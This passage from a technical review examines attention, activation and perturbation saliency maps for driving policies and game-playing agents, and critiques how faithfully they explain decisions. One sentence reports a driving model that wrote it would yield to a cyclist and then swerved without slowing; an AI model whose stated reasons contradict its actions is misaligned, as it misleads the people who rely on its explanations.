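| HCE | 80,180 | 1 | Highway, day | 1.27° | 1.18–1.25° |
| Udacity | 650,690 | 8 | Urban, day | 4.12° | 4.15–4.19° |

Adding attention made almost no difference to accuracy. The maps highlighted lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead, but also trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny argue that highlighting some irrelevant objects is unavoidable, because the attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter and only the later layers can distinguish a bush from a sign.

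They therefore treated the map as a list of candidates and added a second stage to check them:

1. Enlarge the grid of weights eightfold, to the size of the image, and smooth it.
2. Scatter 500 random points over the image, with more points where the weights are higher. The points from successive frames go into one set, with time as a third dimension.
3. Group points that lie close together into blobs with a clustering algorithm, and drop isolated points.
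4. Draw an outline around each blob, set every pixel inside it to zero, and run the network again.
5. Keep the blob on the map only if masking it affects the prediction.

This filter directly tested whether blobs in the raw attention map mattered, and discarded 62 per cent of them as spurious on Comma.ai and 58 per cent on HCE. The paper gives no figure for Udacity, the third dataset.

The exact shares depend on how large an effect a blob needed to have to be kept, and the paper doesn't state a threshold. It also describes the criterion in two ways, as an effect on the network's output and as a loss of accuracy, and these can disagree. Suppose the human driver goes straight, but a shadow makes the policy output 1/r = 0.004. Masking the shadow returns the output to 0, which shows that the shadow influenced the action, but it also makes the prediction more accurate. A filter that keeps only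 blobs whose masking reduces accuracy would remove the shadow, so the map would no longer show what caused the mistake.

### MoNet's map of 36 cells

*Self-Supervised Interpretable End-to-End Learning via Latent Functional Modularity* (Seong and Shim, 2024) presents MoNet, a network that drives a 1/10-scale car through indoor corridors. MoNet has a latent decision vector and an attention layer, which Seong and Shim use to draw saliency maps.

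MoNet's convolutional layers reduce a 224 × 224 pixel camera image to a 6 × 6 grid of cells. The attention layer then performs self-attention over these cells. It computes a query vector and a key vector from each cell, and the score between cells i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns each cell's scores into weights. These weights form a 36 × 36 matrix A, in which row i holds the weights that cell i uses to mix information from all 36 cells.

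Seong and Shim average each column to find out how much weight a cell receives overall:

Āⱼ = (1/36) Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

With three cells instead of 36, the calculation might look like this:

| | Weight on cell 1 | Weight on cell 2 | Weight on cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1's weights | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cell 2's weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cell 3's weights | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Column average | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

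They then arrange the 36 averages in a 6 × 6 grid and enlarge it to 224 × 224 pixels. Averaging the columns makes sense for MoNet because it later averages its 36 output vectors into one. In that average, the vector that the attention layer takes from cell j has a weight of exactly Āⱼ.

In straight corridors the maps showed no particular focus. During turns they highlighted the boundaries of the intersection, and near obstacles they highlighted the obstacles. A person would look in the same places, so the maps are plausible. But the evidence consists of example images, and Seong and Shim didn't mask any region to see whether the steering changed.

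The corridor maps are especially hard to interpret. The weights have to add up to 1, so a flat map has about 1/36 in every cell, whether the policy relies on the walls on both sides or ignores the image altogether. The maps also leave out the planned route, which presumably determines whether the car turns left or right at an intersection. MoNet gets the route from a separate small map of the building and combines it with the image only after the attention layer.

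Each cell covers a square about 37 pixels wide in the resized image, or about 73 × 40 pixels in the original camera image. If a cell contains the edge of a box and the free floor beside it, the map has a single number for both, so it can't show whether the policy responds to the box or to the floor. Two small obstacles in the same cell look like one. Enlarging the grid produces smooth shapes that seem to follow objects, but it adds no detail.

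### From attention to dependence

Getting from "the layer attends to region R" to "the action depends on R" requires several assumptions. These assumptions refer to the vector that an attention layer keeps for each cell or object, usually called a "token".

- A large weight on a token means a large contribution to the layer's output.
- The later layers make use of that contribution.
- The token at R still represents R.
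- Nothing gets past the attention layer by another route. (This one is needed for the converse claim, that regions with small weights don't matter.)

A patch's contribution depends on more than its attention weight, because the layer multiplies each weight by a vector, and the vectors differ in length. Suppose a patch of wall has a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.2, while an obstacle has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 2. Their contributions have lengths of 0.14 and 0.6, so the obstacle contributes about four times as much, although the map shows the wall as more important. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), a study of language models, proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight. According to *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), that study found that common words often receive large weights but have short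 vectors, which reduces their contribution. The same could easily happen with road surface or sky, though neither paper tests images.

A large contribution may still have no effect on the action, because later layers can discard it. This happened with the tree activation in the toy steering policy and with the bushes in Kim and Canny's study.

The link between a token and a place in the image weakens with every layer. Suppose token 2 gets 0.9 of its new value from token 1 in one layer, and the output gets 0.8 of its value from token 2 in the next. A map of the last layer highlights region 2, although 0.72 of the output came from region 1. In the driving planner that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *VLG-Drive*, this mixing begins before the tokens reach the planner, because a vision-language model first processes the camera images together with a text prompt containing the route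 command and the car's recent motion. A token from the top left of an image can therefore carry information about the route or about a pedestrian on the right. The planner's memory holds 1,584 tokens, of which 1,530 correspond to cells in the images. The other 54 have no location, so an attention map drawn over the images cannot show them.

Like most transformers, MoNet adds a layer's input to its output, which is called a residual connection. When it averages its 36 vectors, each cell's original vector has a weight of 1/36 whatever the attention weights are, so a cell that is dark on the map can still affect the steering. Kim and Canny's network has almost no such bypass, because its LSTM receives image features only after the attention layer has weighted them, except for the first frame, which sets the LSTM's initial memory.

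Attention maps could still be right in practice if the premises hold closely enough in a trained driving policy. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) measured how closely they hold for PlanT 2.0, a planner with eight attention layers. Its tokens represent the road layout, the route, the speed limit and individual objects such as cars and pedestrians. The test is cleaner because PlanT 2.0 receives no camera images, so the researchers could remove a single car from a simulated scene without leaving a black patch.

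They removed every object in turn from more than 80,000 scenes and recorded the change in the planned speed, Δv, and the average shift of the planned path, d. They define the relevance of an object as

relevance = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, d / 1.5 m)

and call the object relevant if this is greater than 1. The two constants are noise levels. PlanT's output varies slightly with the order in which it receives the objects, and 99 per cent of those variations are smaller than the constants.

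Lusvarghi and Gozalvez then tried to identify the relevant objects from attention alone, in three ways. "Last" uses the weights of the last layer, and "Sum" adds up the weights of all layers. "Rollout" adds a term for the residual connections to the layers' weight matrices, then multiplies the matrices together to trace each token back to its origin. For each method, they ranked the objects by score, looked for a sharp drop, and counted every object above it as relevant.

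No method found all the relevant objects, and the settings that found more of them also flagged many more irrelevant ones. The Last method did worst throughout, as expected if the tokens are thoroughly mixed by the eighth layer. Rollout corrects for mixing and residual connections but wasn't consistently better than Sum. Attention worked well on straight single-lane roads, where there are few candidate objects, and less well on multi-lane roads and at intersections.

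These results may somewhat understate attention's accuracy. An object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second falls below the noise level and counts as irrelevant, so some false alarms may be real effects too small for the test to confirm. Removing objects one at a time also misses causes that can substitute for each other, such as two stopped cars in the same lane. Still, the noise level can't explain why attention missed objects whose removal did change the plan.

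Masking can catch an attention map's false alarms, but not its omissions. Kim and Canny's second stage checks each blob by masking it, so the attention weights only need to supply a good shortlist. Masking a handful of blobs is also much faster than masking 200 cells. But the filter never tests a region that the attention map left dark, so it would not have recovered the relevant objects that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's methods missed.

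### An attention branch for a frozen policy

Policies without attention layers have no attention weights to display. *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch* (Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues, 2022) extends one such policy with a branch that produces a map. The policy controls a household robot with a deep Q-network, which estimates the long-run reward of moving forward, turning left and turning right, then picks the best action. Its inputs are the distance and angle to the next waypoint and an image in which another network has coloured every pixel as furniture, wall or floor. After training in a simulator, the robot reached its goal in 45 of 50 simulated trials and 8 of 10 real ones.

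The group then froze the policy and attached an attention branch, a few extra convolutional layers that take in the policy's convolutional features. They trained the branch to predict the policy's choice of action. The branch ends in three feature maps, one for each action. Averaging all the cells in a map gives the score for its action, and averaging the three maps together gives the saliency map.

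For left and right turns, the average saliency map was brightest on the side the robot was turning towards. The highlighting in VisualBackProp's maps stayed near the centre of the image for all three actions. Moving the waypoint from left to right while keeping the image fixed shifted the highlighting from furniture on the left to furniture on the right, so the branch's map reflects the goal as well as the image.

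This method is strictly post-hoc, since the policy's weights never change, but its maps may not show what the policy relied on. Suppose the policy turns left because there is a wardrobe on the right, while the branch has learned to predict "left" from the open floor on the left. As long as the wardrobe and the open floor occur together, the branch will predict the policy's action perfectly but highlight the wrong region. Sharing the policy's convolutional layers limits what information the branch can use, but not how it uses it.

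Maruyama and colleagues tested their maps by deleting and restoring the highlighted regions, and the branch's maps did better than both VisualBackProp and random ones. But they measured how often the branch still predicted the policy's original action, so the test shows only that the maps are faithful to the branch. Running the altered images through the Q-network would have tested whether the maps are faithful to the policy.

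Averaging the three feature maps can also make a cell that favours no action look more important than one that favours a particular action. A cell with values of 0, 1.5 and 0 for forward, left and right favours turning left, but its average is only 0.5. A cell with values of 1, 1 and 1 favours no action, but its average is 1. The maps for left and right turns still differ, which suggests that averaging didn't make them useless.

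### Training for more varied feature maps

Another approach is to change the policy so that its maps become more informative. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, started from TCP, a network that drives in the CARLA simulator with one front camera, and added a diversity loss to its training. For each feature map l, the loss applies softmax over the positions in the grid and scales the result by the map's average activation relative to the most active map. This gives a value ŝₗ(i, j) at every position, and the loss is

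L_div = −Σᵢⱼ maxₗ ŝₗ(i, j)

If two equally active feature maps on a grid of two cells both have the values 0.9 and 0.1, the maxima at each cell add up to 1.0 and the loss is −1.0. If the second map has 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the loss is −1.8. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the feature maps to peak in different places.

The new network, DTCP, drove better, raising the driving score on one set of test routes from 53.1 to 61.9. This score combines progress with penalties for infractions. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn drew saliency maps with EigenCam, which extracts the dominant pattern from the activations of the image encoder's last layer. Like VisualBackProp, it uses neither gradients nor the layers that compute the command.

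The maps were compared with the true positions of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. "Coverage" is the share of the objects' area that the map highlights, and "precision" is the share of the highlighted area that lies on the objects.

| CARLA town | Coverage, TCP | Coverage, DTCP | Precision, TCP | Precision, DTCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Town 2 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
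| Town 3 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Town 5 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn interpret the higher coverage as a stronger focus on what matters for driving. The unchanged precision suggests instead that the maps highlight more of the image. If coverage triples or quadruples while the same small fraction of the highlighted area lies on objects, that area has probably grown several times over. The overlap with the road surface also rose, from 0.02 or less to between 0.30 and 0.41, which is consistent with a larger highlighted area.

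The paper also reports how strongly the amount of highlighting correlates with the steering. The correlations for DTCP's two steering outputs are 0.12 and 0.19, which means that highlighting accounts for about 1.5 and 3.5 per cent of the variation in steering. For TCP they are −0.22 and −0.06. By these figures, DTCP explains only 30 per cent as much variation as TCP in the first output, although the paper claims it explains three times as much. A correlation between highlighting and steering also doesn't show that the highlighted regions cause the steering, and the paper includes no masking test.

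The diversity loss changes the policy during training, so it isn't a post-hoc method. EigenCam is post-hoc, but its maps of DTCP explain only DTCP. An engineer can't use them to find out why an existing TCP-driven car ran a red light.

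## Maps made by altering the image, and tests of whether a map is faithful

Perturbation saliency maps how much each region of an image affects a policy's output by altering that region and running the policy again. It needs no access to the network's internals. Researchers also alter images to test maps made in other ways, such as from activations or attention weights.

### Blurring one patch at a time

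Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, applied the idea to networks that had learned to play Atari video games. They avoided grey squares, which add edges and a colour that were never in the scene, and blurred each patch instead. Write I for the current frame and A for a blurred copy of it. M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point (i, j) and fades towards 0 with distance. The altered frame is

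Φ(I, i, j) = I · (1 − M) + A · M

with the multiplications done pixel by pixel. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in the frame and 0.3 in the blurred copy. At the centre of the patch it becomes about 0.3. Five pixels away, where M is about 0.61, it becomes 0.50, and at fifteen pixels it hardly changes. The score of the point is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

where π_u is the list of scores, one per action, that the network computes just before it turns them into probabilities. For a policy with a single steering output, this reduces to half the squared change in 1/r. Squaring keeps the ranking but exaggerates the contrast. If blurring the kerb changes 1/r by 0.006 and blurring a parked car changes it by 0.002, the kerb scores nine times as high. It also discards the direction of the change.

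Greydanus and colleagues computed a score at every fifth pixel of an 80 × 80 frame, so each map takes 256 runs of the network. At ten frames a second, mapping every frame in one second of driving would take 2,560 runs.

Blurring can also miss regions that affect the steering, because it leaves evenly coloured areas unchanged. The side of a large white lorry would score zero except near its edges, even if removing the lorry would make the car drive straight on.

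### Agents that copy the answer

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their saliency maps could expose bad policies by training some on purpose. They added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the move a strong player would make, then trained agents to predict that player's moves. They trained control agents the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels. All of the agents learned to play at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents with useful hints.

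Planting a cue is a good test because the experimenters know beforehand what a faithful map should show. The same test could be run on a driving policy by training it on images with a coded marker in one corner.

Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

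| Answer | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18 out of 31, but 13 students still failed to choose the control agent with the evidence on the screen. Every student saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice, so some of the improvement may come from a second viewing. The task was also easier than most real ones, because a row of dots above the game is obviously the wrong thing to look at, whereas a driving policy's wrong cue may be an ordinary part of the road.

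### Shifting the highlighted pixels

Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA tested PilotNet's maps by shifting pixels sideways and recording the change in 1/r. They took the regions that VisualBackProp, their activation-based method, scored above a threshold, and extended them by 30 pixels, a distance they chose by trial. They shifted only these regions, then only the background, and finally the whole image. For each shift size, they plotted the median change over 200 images.

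Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image did, and the change grew in proportion to the shift. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The proportionality is the most convincing part of this result. Cutting up the image may well disrupt the network's output, but it's hard to see why that alone would make the steering change in proportion to the shift and reverse direction when the shift does.

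The test has no control region of equal area. If a policy depended equally on every pixel and the extended regions covered 70 per cent of the image, moving them would have more than twice the effect of moving the rest, but so would moving a random 70 per cent. Bojarski and colleagues don't report what share of the image their regions covered, but it was probably large, because extending by 30 pixels turns a single highlighted pixel into a patch about 61 pixels across. The input of the later PilotNet is 113 pixels high, so such a patch would span more than half its height.

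The background regions should match the highlighted ones in more than area. Sliding plain asphalt or sky sideways leaves most of its pixel values unchanged, so moving the background was bound to have less effect. A fairer comparison would move regions of the same total area picked out by an ordinary edge detector. If that changed the steering just as much, the experiment would show that PilotNet responds to edges, as nearly any road-following policy does, and finding those edges would be little evidence in favor of VisualBackProp.

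The experiment also tests all the highlighted regions together, so it can't show whether the brightest part of the map matters more than the faintest part above the threshold.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion, the two scores in the earlier comparison of six-camera planners, do test the ranking. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) attributes both to Petsiuk and colleagues (2018). The evaluator plots the output after each removal or restoration, and the score is the area under the curve. A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

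An invented policy outputs 0 on a blank image and 1/r = 0.010 on an image in which the kerb contributes 0.006, the lane line 0.003, a parked car 0.001 and a billboard nothing. Map A ranks the four regions in that order. Map B ranks them lane line, billboard, kerb, car. The table gives the share of the original command remaining after each step.

| Regions removed or restored | A, deletion | A, insertion | B, deletion | B, insertion |
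|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Area | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Map A does better on both tests. Each map's two areas sum to 1 because the contributions in this policy are additive, so the second test is redundant here. The second test adds information when one region can substitute for another. Suppose the policy needs either the left-hand or the right-hand line and ignores everything else. A map that ranks both lines first has a deletion area of 0.375, because removing one line does nothing, but an insertion area of 0.875, because restoring one line is enough.

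Perturbation saliency fails on this second policy because it blurs only one line at a time and gives both lines a score of zero. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) make this criticism more generally in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*. They argue that because each perturbation alters only one small area, the method misses the joint effect of several areas, and an agent that sees only the highlighted parts of the image may not choose the same action.

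VisionMask trains a separate network to draw a mask for each possible action while the policy stays frozen. The training rewards masks that preserve the chosen action when the policy receives only the part of the image inside the mask, and that leave no action clearly favored when it receives only the part outside. The table shows how often the masked image led to the original action in the VisionMask paper's tests.

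| Environment | Greydanus and colleagues | RISE | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 16.9% | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Enduro (racing game) | 27.4% | 90.3% | 98.7% |
| Seaquest | 44.6% | 92.0% | 99.6% |
| MsPacman | 46.1% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| VizDoom | 75.2% | 83.8% | 87.8% |
| Highway driving simulator | 92.7% | 82.5% | 98.1% |

The low figures in the first column support the criticism, but with caveats. RISE, which masks regions at random, does well partly because its maps include almost every pixel, so the "masked" image is close to the original. VisionMask trains on nearly the same quantity that the table measures. The maps of Greydanus and colleagues were never meant as masks. When they are used that way, a ball with a middling score is blended half and half with the background, which may be enough to confuse the agent. On the highway simulator, the closest of these environments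 to ordinary driving, the two methods have almost the same deletion and insertion areas, at 20.9 and 24.7 per cent for the older method and 19.8 and 25.8 per cent for VisionMask.

Steering poses a problem that game actions and image classes don't. On a straight road the right command is 0, and a policy may also output 0 for a blank image. Both curves then start and end at the same value, and the deletion curve may stay flat regardless of removal order. An evaluator can leave out such frames or choose a replacement image on which the policy would turn. Dividing by the original command also fails when that command is 0, so it's safer to plot the absolute change in 1/r than the share of the original command.

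Scores also depend on the fill used for removed parts of the image. When Zuo and colleagues varied the fill for VisionMask on Super Mario Bros, black gave the best deletion area of four options (16.8 per cent) and the worst insertion area (51.7 per cent). The game's background colour gave 20.4 and 67.5 per cent. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, changing the fill even changed whether Grad-CAM or a gradient-weighted attention method ranked first on deletion.

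The network's confidence on the frame also affects the score. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a pedestrian detector's deletion scores varied with the strength of the detection. Even at equal strength, the same detector and map-making method got different scores on two sets of street video. Neither of these studies concerns a driving policy, but nothing in their results is specific to scans or detectors. A deletion score is useful for comparing two maps of one policy on the same frames with the same fill, but much less useful for deciding whether one policy is easier to explain than another.

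### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check, which is to replace a network's learned weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the new map looks like the trained network's map, the map can't be showing what the network learned. Some methods fail this check. According to *Sparks of Explainability*, their maps can stay coherent and plausible even when the network is random.

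VisualBackProp always fails a test that randomises only the fully connected layers, because its maps do not depend on those layers. EigenCam, which Mirzaie and Rosenhahn used, fails in the same way, and so does any map taken from an attention layer when the test randomises only the layers after it.

In the toy steering policy from earlier, an activation map ranks the tree (0.9) above the lane (0.4), although only the lane affects the steering. Suppose a random controller computes steering = 0.1 × lane + 0.8 × tree instead. Removing the lane now changes the steering by 0.04, and removing the tree changes it by 0.72. The activation map is the same for both policies, so its ranking is correct for the second but not the first, and the map alone can't be used to distinguish them.

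Randomising the convolutional layers will change the activations, but lane lines and kerbs may stay visible in the map, because a filter with random weights still responds differently where the brightness of the image changes. The 2016 experiments with VisualBackProp are somewhat reassuring, since the maps came to highlight lane markings only as training went on.

Failing the check doesn't prove that a map is wrong about the trained policy. PilotNet's maps fail it for the controller, yet the regions they highlighted did affect the steering. Failure means that any agreement between map and policy depends on how training happened to shape the network, and that someone has to verify it for each new policy. Passing the check proves even less, because a map could change completely with every new set of weights and be wrong each time.

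Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, go further and conclude from these results that policies should write out their reasons in the same pass that produces the action. They expect this to eliminate mismatches between the reasons and the action. The driving model that wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then swerved without slowing is a clear counterexample.

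### From a map to a prediction

Even a map that passes all of these tests shows only which parts of the image the policy is sensitive to, but people usually want to know what the policy has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about reinforcement learning agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver in the game but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

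Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in a fixed form: these objects are salient, therefore the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour. Researchers can then change the objects and test whether the prediction holds.

Their main example comes from Breakout, where players bounce a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often break a narrow tunnel through the wall and send the ball above the bricks. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, so a viewer might infer that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Greydanus and colleagues had described their own Breakout agent as entering a "tunneling mode" when the far left of the wall became salient.

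If an agent has a general idea of a tunnel, the highlighting should follow the tunnel wherever it goes. Atrey and colleagues tested this with a version of the game that let them move objects directly. They mirrored the wall of bricks, which moved the tunnel to the other side, either alone or together with the ball and paddle. They also slid the wall sideways by various amounts. The strong highlighting did not carry over to the new tunnel, so the agent had not learned a rule that applied to all tunnels.

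The experiment refutes the claim about tunnels, but the map could still be faithful. An agent that had learned to aim only at the left-hand side of the wall would produce the same pattern, and a map whose highlight disappeared when the tunnel moved would accurately reflect that narrow skill. The tunnel interpretation came from the observers. For this reason, Atrey and colleagues suggest using saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments to confirm them.

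The same approach works for cars. PilotNet's maps highlighted parked cars on a street with no painted lanes, which naturally suggests that the network used them to find the edge of the road. This interpretation leads to two predictions that do not follow from the map alone. If the row of parked cars stood half a metre further out, the policy should steer half a metre further from the kerb. A single car parked in the middle of an empty lot should not have the same influence.

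### Images unlike anything in training

Almost every test so far produces images unlike any in the training data, by blurring a patch of road, blacking it out or displacing a strip of lane marking. The action may therefore change because the image is odd, rather than because the policy needed what was there. Atrey and colleagues put the objection in causal terms. In the real world, the state of the scene determines the pixels, and the pixels determine the action. Saliency methods change the pixels directly, to values that no state of the scene could produce, and nobody knows how the network should behave on such images.

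The error can make a region's score too high or too low. A policy might respond to a grey box over an irrelevant bush as if it were the back of a van and brake, which gives the bush a high score. If it responds to a blurred pedestrian as it would to a sharp one, the pedestrian gets a low score.

One reply is to fill the removed region with something realistic. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, did this for six driving policies by erasing pedestrians from real camera frames. They outlined each pedestrian with a segmentation program, widened the outline by 9 pixels, and used an inpainting network to fill in the background. For the one policy that also used lidar, they deleted the laser points inside the pedestrian's box.

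They checked the edits in two ways. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images but in only 8.5 per cent of the edited ones. They also pasted inpainted patches onto empty road, which shifted the plans 5 to 17 per cent as much as removing a pedestrian did. This second check measures the unnatural-image problem directly, and the problem was small here. Any study that masks regions could include a similar check.

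For comparison, they darkened each frame, tinted it blue and added noise to imitate night, which shouldn't change the right path much. In 246 scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path, this moved every policy's plan further on average than removing the pedestrian did. Removing the pedestrian had the larger effect in only 4 to 23 per cent of scenes, depending on the policy. Some reaction to the filter is understandable, since a careful driver may slow down at night and the filtered image is itself unusual, but a policy that reacts more to the lighting than to a pedestrian isn't driving as intended.

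The car was stationary in most of these recordings, so staying put was often correct. The group therefore reran each scene after telling the policy that the car was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would pass within a metre of the person. Restoring the pedestrian led to genuine avoidance in 15 of them, or 1.9 per cent. The false speeds are open to the same objection that the inpainting was meant to answer, because some of these policies also receive earlier frames, which show a stationary car. At the true speeds there were 53 such cases and one avoidance, also 1.9 per cent, though one avoidance is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

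For most of these scenes, a saliency map that highlighted the pedestrian would look very plausible but be nearly useless. The size of an effect can also mislead. Among the 121 cases at the true speed where the plan clearly moved, it ended up further from the pedestrian in 43 and closer in 42. A map that shows only how much a region matters would not distinguish between these two groups.

Even when inpainting removes an object, it can leave the object's shadow or its reflection in a wet road. With several cameras, it also has to remove the object consistently from every view. Yang, Huang and colleagues edited only the front camera's images and discarded frames in which the pedestrian appeared in another view.

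A simulator avoids these difficulties because it can delete an object from the scene and redraw the image, including shadows, from every camera. Atrey and colleagues did the equivalent in Breakout. However, a policy trained on real video may respond abnormally to simulated images, edited or not, and an explanation that holds in simulation may not hold on the road. A policy trained in simulation may also respond abnormally to real images. One of the six policies in the pedestrian study had trained only in a simulator, and on real frames it moved towards the pedestrian more often than away.

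Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the experimenter intended. Suppose a bus has stopped and three cars are waiting behind it. Deleting the bus leaves the cars queued behind nothing, and a policy that still slows down may be responding to the queue. If the cars react and drive off, the experimenter has altered four objects and can't attribute the whole effect to removing the bus.

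Image generators can add things to an image as well as remove them. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image classification, defines a visual counterfactual explanation as an image that looks realistic, stays close to the original and makes the classifier choose a different class. For a steering policy, it might be an image of the same junction with one change that makes the car turn right. Such an image shows one change that is enough to alter the decision, but many other changes may also be enough, and it doesn't show which parts of the original image produced the decision.

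Luu and colleagues use a saliency method to choose where to edit the image. This is a sensible way to find a counterfactual quickly, but it tests a saliency map poorly because the search never tries edits in regions the map marked as low-saliency.

A more neutral procedure appears in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026). It runs as follows:

1. An object detector lists what is in the front camera's image.
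2. A vision-language model reads the list and the image, and proposes at most one edit.
3. The program checks the proposal against a fixed list of permitted edits and skips the scene if it doesn't fit.
4. An image generator carries out the edit.
5. The planner runs again with the edited image, while its other inputs, including the car's past motion and its intended route, stay the same.

Here the choice of edit doesn't depend on any map of the policy. But the generator redraws the picture, so it can alter a lane line while adding a traffic cone. The researchers wrote its instructions by hand to limit unrelated changes, which makes them less of a problem but doesn't measure them. The fixed inputs may also contradict the new image. If the edit adds a pedestrian ten metres ahead, a real car would normally already be slowing down, but the record of past motion shows it travelling at full speed.

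Inpainting with an empty-road check seems the safest of these options for erasing a single object from real footage. A simulator is better when the object affects much of the scene, or for finding out where the car ends up.

### From one frame to a whole drive

All of these edits apply to single frames or short recordings, but a driving policy acts many times a second, so a policy with a memory can tolerate the loss of any single frame. Suppose a policy estimates the position of an obstacle by adding 0.8 of its previous estimate to 0.2 of what it sees now. Erasing the obstacle from one frame weakens the estimate by 20 per cent, from five frames in a row by 67 per cent, and from ten by 89 per cent. A single-frame map would show the obstacle as a minor influence, although the policy depends on it completely.

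Greydanus and colleagues blur only the latest frame, which may have affected one of their best-known findings. Their Pong agent won over 95 per cent of its games, often with a shot that the computer opponent couldn't return. While the agent was setting up this shot, the maps highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. The group concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the agent also had a recurrent memory that could have carried the ball's path forward from earlier frames. Blurring the ball in every frame, or changing how the opponent moves, would have helped to show whether the agent was following a routine or remembering the ball's path.

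*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to look for a driving policy's weaknesses and generates new training scenarios from them. It breaks up the policy's internal activations into a few recurring visual "concepts" and combines the maps of the strongest ones into a single heatmap. To test the heatmaps, Do and colleagues took a sequence of 13 frames from a turn, masked the hottest regions in each one, and ran the policy again.

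The steering differed clearly from the original in the early and middle frames. The curves converged again near the eighth keyframe, where the policy commanded a hard turn of about −1.0. As a control, which the PilotNet test lacked, Do and colleagues masked the same number of patches, two per frame, at random positions, and the steering barely changed.

They conclude that the highlighted regions are causally necessary for the decision. The comparison with random patches supports this for the early and middle frames. In the hard turn, though, the policy steered the same way without those regions, so by this test they were not necessary there. Do and colleagues suggest that the overall geometry of the scene drives this turn. Saturation is another possible explanation, as in the earlier tanh example. If the wheel can't turn past −1.0, the masked regions could have been contributing strongly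 to a command already at its limit, and removing them would not visibly change it.

The evidence is also thin, consisting of one sequence and a plot. Two random patches will often land on sky or plain road, where masking has little effect on any policy. Patches at the same height in the image and with similar contrast would have been a harder test. It's unclear whether the policy ran on the recorded frames or drove the car while its input was masked. If it ran on recorded frames, the curves meet because the later frames are the same whatever the policy did earlier. If it drove the car, they would meet only if the car had returned to a similar position, which would be a much more interesting result.

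SPHINX's success as a training tool doesn't show whether its heatmaps are faithful either. Retraining on its scenarios raised the average success rate of DAVE-2, the 2016 NVIDIA steering network, from 22 to 86 per cent on a set of dangerous situations, compared with 58 per cent for the better of two rival generators. But SPHINX also uses measures of the policy's uncertainty, its changes of steering and a vision-language model's critique, so the comparison doesn't show how much the heatmaps contributed.

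Masking a region can also change the output a lot at a moment when the change barely affects the car's route. For example, a car might be approaching a parked van on an otherwise empty road. At 60 metres, masking a shadow changes 1/r by 0.004, and the car corrects itself in the next frame. At 20 metres, masking the edge of the van changes 1/r by only 0.001, but that is enough to send the car round the other side. A frame-by-frame map would rank the shadow above the van because masking the shadow changed 1/r more.

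Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DEFT*, measure separately when a decision is pivotal and what visual evidence supports it. Their robots follow written directions through simulated buildings, using a large language model to choose each move. In one failure, a robot recognised a staircase on its fifth move but went down when the directions were to go up, and never recovered.

Finding the pivotal moments involves changing the robot's actions instead of its images. At each step, a small network either keeps the robot's chosen action or replaces it with a random one. The network is trained to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the total reward close to what the robot would have received without the replacements. It therefore learns to replace actions where a mistake is harmless and keep those where a mistake would reduce the reward too much. The steps it leaves alone are the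 pivotal ones. This is a closed-loop measurement because each altered action affects the rest of the route.

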